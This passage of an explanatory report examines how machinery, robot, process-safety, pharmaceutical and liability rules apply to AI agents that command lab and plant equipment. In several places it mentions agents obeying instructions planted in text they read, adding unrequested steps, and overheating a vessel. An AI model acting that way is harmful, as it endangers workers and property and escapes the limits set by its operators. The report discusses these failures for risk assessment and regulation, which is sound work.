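- Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the design must not allow later changes to settings that could create a hazard.
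- The machine must keep a record of interventions in its safety software.

The maker of a robot arm therefore has to consider bad commands sent through the device API, whether by an agent or a faulty script. The second requirement also applies to the edited joint limit in ArmedAgent if the new limit could create a hazard.

The regulation would not cover the ethanol vessel's heater, because a machine must have at least one moving part. It also excludes machines specially built for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories, but a robot arm bought from a catalogue would not normally qualify for this exclusion. Its main concern is health and safety, so a command that ruins a month of samples without endangering anyone is largely outside its scope.

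### Standards for robots and for AI near safety systems

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received a new edition in 2025, 14 years after the previous one. Part 1 is for robot makers and part 2 is for companies that install robots in working cells. The new edition makes functional safety requirements more explicit and adds cybersecurity. While a worker controls the robot with a hand-held pendant, no other source, including an agent, may start a movement. The standard covers the robot's hazards and protective functions but includes no test of whether a language model chooses sensible movements. In the EU, following the standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has published a reference to it.

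ISO and the IEC published a report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. The report contains no requirements, and they have been developing it into a fuller specification, TS 22440. It classifies uses of AI by how they relate to a safety function. A model that decided when to cut the heater's power would be part of the safety function. The ethanol vessel's agent is outside that function, but it can still affect safety by causing situations where the cut-out has to act more often.

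Suppose the cut-out fails once in 1,000 demands. If a faulty controller calls on it once a year, the expected interval between accidents is 1,000 years. If a careless agent calls on it once a week, the interval falls to about 19 years with the same cut-out.

Other AI standards offer operators little help so far. CISA and its partners found in December 2025 that international technical standards for AI were broadly designed for office and business IT.

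### When a new setting counts as a change

Chemical plants have long had to review changes before making them, a practice called management of change. US law requires this under 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, shown as current on 13 August 2026). The rule covers processes with more than set amounts of listed chemicals, or with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid, about 5,700 litres of ethanol. The small vessel is far below that threshold, so the following examples assume a plant-sized version.

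Paragraph (l) of the rule, reproduced in the US Department of Energy handbook *Management of Change* (2004), requires written procedures for changes to "process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures". Before any such change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", one that meets the design specification.

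The paragraph does not specify whether a new setpoint is a change. OSHA, which enforces the rule, comes close to answering this in a non-mandatory appendix. Operators need the flexibility to adjust a process within the limits their employer sets, but running it outside them requires a management-of-change review.

| Event at the plant-sized vessel, limit 70 °C | Review needed? |
|---|---|
| The agent moves the setpoint from 62 to 65 °C | No, it stays inside the approved limits |
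| The agent wants to run at 75 °C | Yes, before it does so |
| Someone raises the limit to 75 °C | Yes, even if the setpoint stays at 65 °C |
| The plant first lets an agent choose setpoints | Yes, the technology and the procedures both change |
| An identical heater replaces a broken one | No, it is a replacement in kind |
| A newer language model replaces the old one | Probably |

The first answer relies on advice that predates language models, so OSHA could take a stricter view of an agent than of an operator. An agent can also make hundreds of small adjustments a day, all within limits, and whoever set those limits may not have considered the combination.

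The last row is the least settled. A plant operator might argue that the new model is a replacement in kind because it does the same job through the same functions. But while a heater's design specification covers nearly everything that matters, a specification such as "chooses setpoints between 20 and 70 °C" omits how often the agent adds steps or follows instructions planted in the text it reads. A careful operator would name the tested model and harness in the specification, so that any other version triggers a review.

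The classification matters because there may be little record of a wrong one. OSHA (2006) confirmed in a letter that paragraph (l) does not require employers to keep a file proving that a repair was a replacement in kind, although other parts of the rule require information about the equipment. If a plant treats a model upgrade as a replacement in kind, an investigator might later find no record that anyone had considered it.

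A small laboratory in the United States comes under OSHA's laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, which requires a chemical hygiene plan that identifies the operations needing the employer's advance approval. The laboratory could use this plan to list the agent commands that need human confirmation, which would make confirmation part of a legally required plan as well as a software setting.

### Drug manufacture

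Medicine makers in the EU follow guidelines on good manufacturing practice, which inspectors use to judge their factories. A new annex on AI, *Annex 22*, is still a draft. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international group of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it from July to October 2025. The draft would exclude language models from critical applications (those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity) on the grounds that such models may give different outputs for identical inputs.

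In less critical work, the draft would allow them, with qualified staff responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable. After any change to an AI model allowed in critical work, the system around it or the process, the company must assess whether the model needs retesting and justify any decision not to retest.

Under Q8, an international guideline on pharmaceutical development, a drug maker can have regulators approve a "design space" of conditions that give acceptable quality. Only moving a setting outside that space counts as a change, which would normally need regulatory approval. But the draft annex would bar an agent from choosing a reactor's temperature, even within the design space, if that temperature directly affects product quality.

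A script that an agent writes and does not change afterwards, like QuEra's laser script, might be acceptable because it gives the same output for the same input. The company could arguably validate it like other software, under the existing rules for computerised systems.

The final annex may not keep the exclusion. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider whether guardrails could make language models acceptable in critical work. One question in the workshop announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, is whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the planned publication date for the annex, which was still a draft on 4 November.

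Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that it would make little difference if the European Medicines Agency (EMA) dropped its proposed ban on generative AI in critical good manufacturing practice (GMP), because language models could still fail the other requirements in the draft rules. For example, the draft rules also require proof that test data was not used in training, and companies that buy a language model usually don't know what it was trained on.

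*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, gives an example of why change control matters. A client used an AI tool to rate the risk of production faults, and staff approved each rating. Months later, a comparison between sites showed that the tool had never rated any fault at one packaging site as high-risk, because its training data came from a site that made sterile products. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a new site. A laboratory that moves an agent from one instrument to another could adopt the same rule.

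### Who answers for a harmful command

An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong information about fares. Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

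That leaves several people and companies who might be liable, often more than one at a time.

| Party | Example of a failure | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as the laboratory | It leaves 170 °C in the limits file | Workplace safety law, negligence |
| Integrator, who connects the agent | It leaves a path around the validation layer | Contract, negligence |
| Device maker | Its robot arm moves past a safety limit on command | Product liability, machinery rules |
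| Model developer | Its model follows planted text and overheats a vessel | Product liability in the EU, less settled elsewhere |

Liability usually falls first on the organization operating the device, because employers must provide safe equipment and generally answer for their employees' mistakes at work. A laboratory would therefore normally remain liable even if one of its chemists approved a bad dose. In the United States, workers' compensation usually prevents an injured employee from suing the employer for negligence, so the employee may sue the makers of the equipment or software instead.

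An integrator can take on a manufacturer's duties without intending to. Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who links several machines so that they work as a single whole can count as the manufacturer of the combination. This might apply to a laboratory that has an agent coordinate a robot arm and a liquid handler. Someone who modifies a machine, physically or digitally, can also take on a manufacturer's duties if the original maker did not foresee the change and it requires new protective measures.

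Directive 2024/2853 on product liability changes the position of model developers in the EU. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can presume the defect or the causal link when the technical evidence is too complex. The directive compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property. A chemist could claim for a burnt hand, but a laboratory could not claim for a destroyed spectrometer, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The laboratory would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

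A heater that exceeds its own limit is plainly defective, but it is unclear whether a general-purpose model is defective if it sends 72 °C instead of 72 °F, because its developer probably warned about such mistakes and the laboratory could have blocked the command. No court seems to have published a judgment yet on how to divide responsibility for physical damage caused by a language-model agent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims remain subject to each country's own law.

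The 2026 amendment to the AI Act puts some pressure on suppliers by introducing fines for failing to meet existing duties to share information, such as the duty to give a company what it needs from its model supplier to make a high-risk system comply. CISA and its partners advise operators to agree on everyone's role beforehand, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident. For the ethanol vessel, such an agreement would specify who sets the process limit, who tests a new model and who keeps the log. Without a log of each command and approval, it may be impossible to tell whether the agent, the driver or a person caused the damage.

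### Are the existing rules enough?

Some engineers and regulators argue that existing machine-safety rules are sufficient because they apply no matter who or what gives the command. Separate rules for agents could also overlap with existing ones or contradict them, which is why EU legislators moved the requirements for AI in machines into the machinery rules. The technology also changes faster than committees can write standards. The new edition of ISO 10218 took 14 years, and a test written for the models of 2025 would already be out of date.

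One reason for rules specific to agents is that a command can be unsafe without breaking any machine limit, such as heating the ethanol to 90 °C. Traditional safety rules also assume that someone has analysed in advance how a controller can fail, and this analysis is much harder for a model that may add a step from memory or obey a sentence in an email. The same EU amendment reflects this difficulty by listing unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack among the risks specific to AI. It also places "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in the codes that assessment bodies must use to define their expertise.

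The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The existing rules are sound for hazards that hardware can detect and stop, such as overheating or an arm striking a person, and a laboratory gains more from following them than from waiting for new ones. They offer much less protection against unrequested actions, planted text, stale readings and model changes, and some of the strictest rules do not apply to many research laboratories. Those gaps call for tests of the whole agent, including its harness and device, which the operator repeats whenever any of these changes. No law or international standard described here sets out such tests for agents that operate equipment.

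Anthropic plans to build further safety evaluations with its launch partners for the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which is a company's specification rather than a standard from a body like ISO. It is also preparing a "physical safety roadmap" aimed at preventing misuse, and has promised deployment guidance. None of these would bind a laboratory or a device maker unless a contract, an insurer or a regulator adopted it. Anthropic also sells the model that many of these agents use, so the evaluations would be more convincing if an outside body could repeat them and publish the failures.
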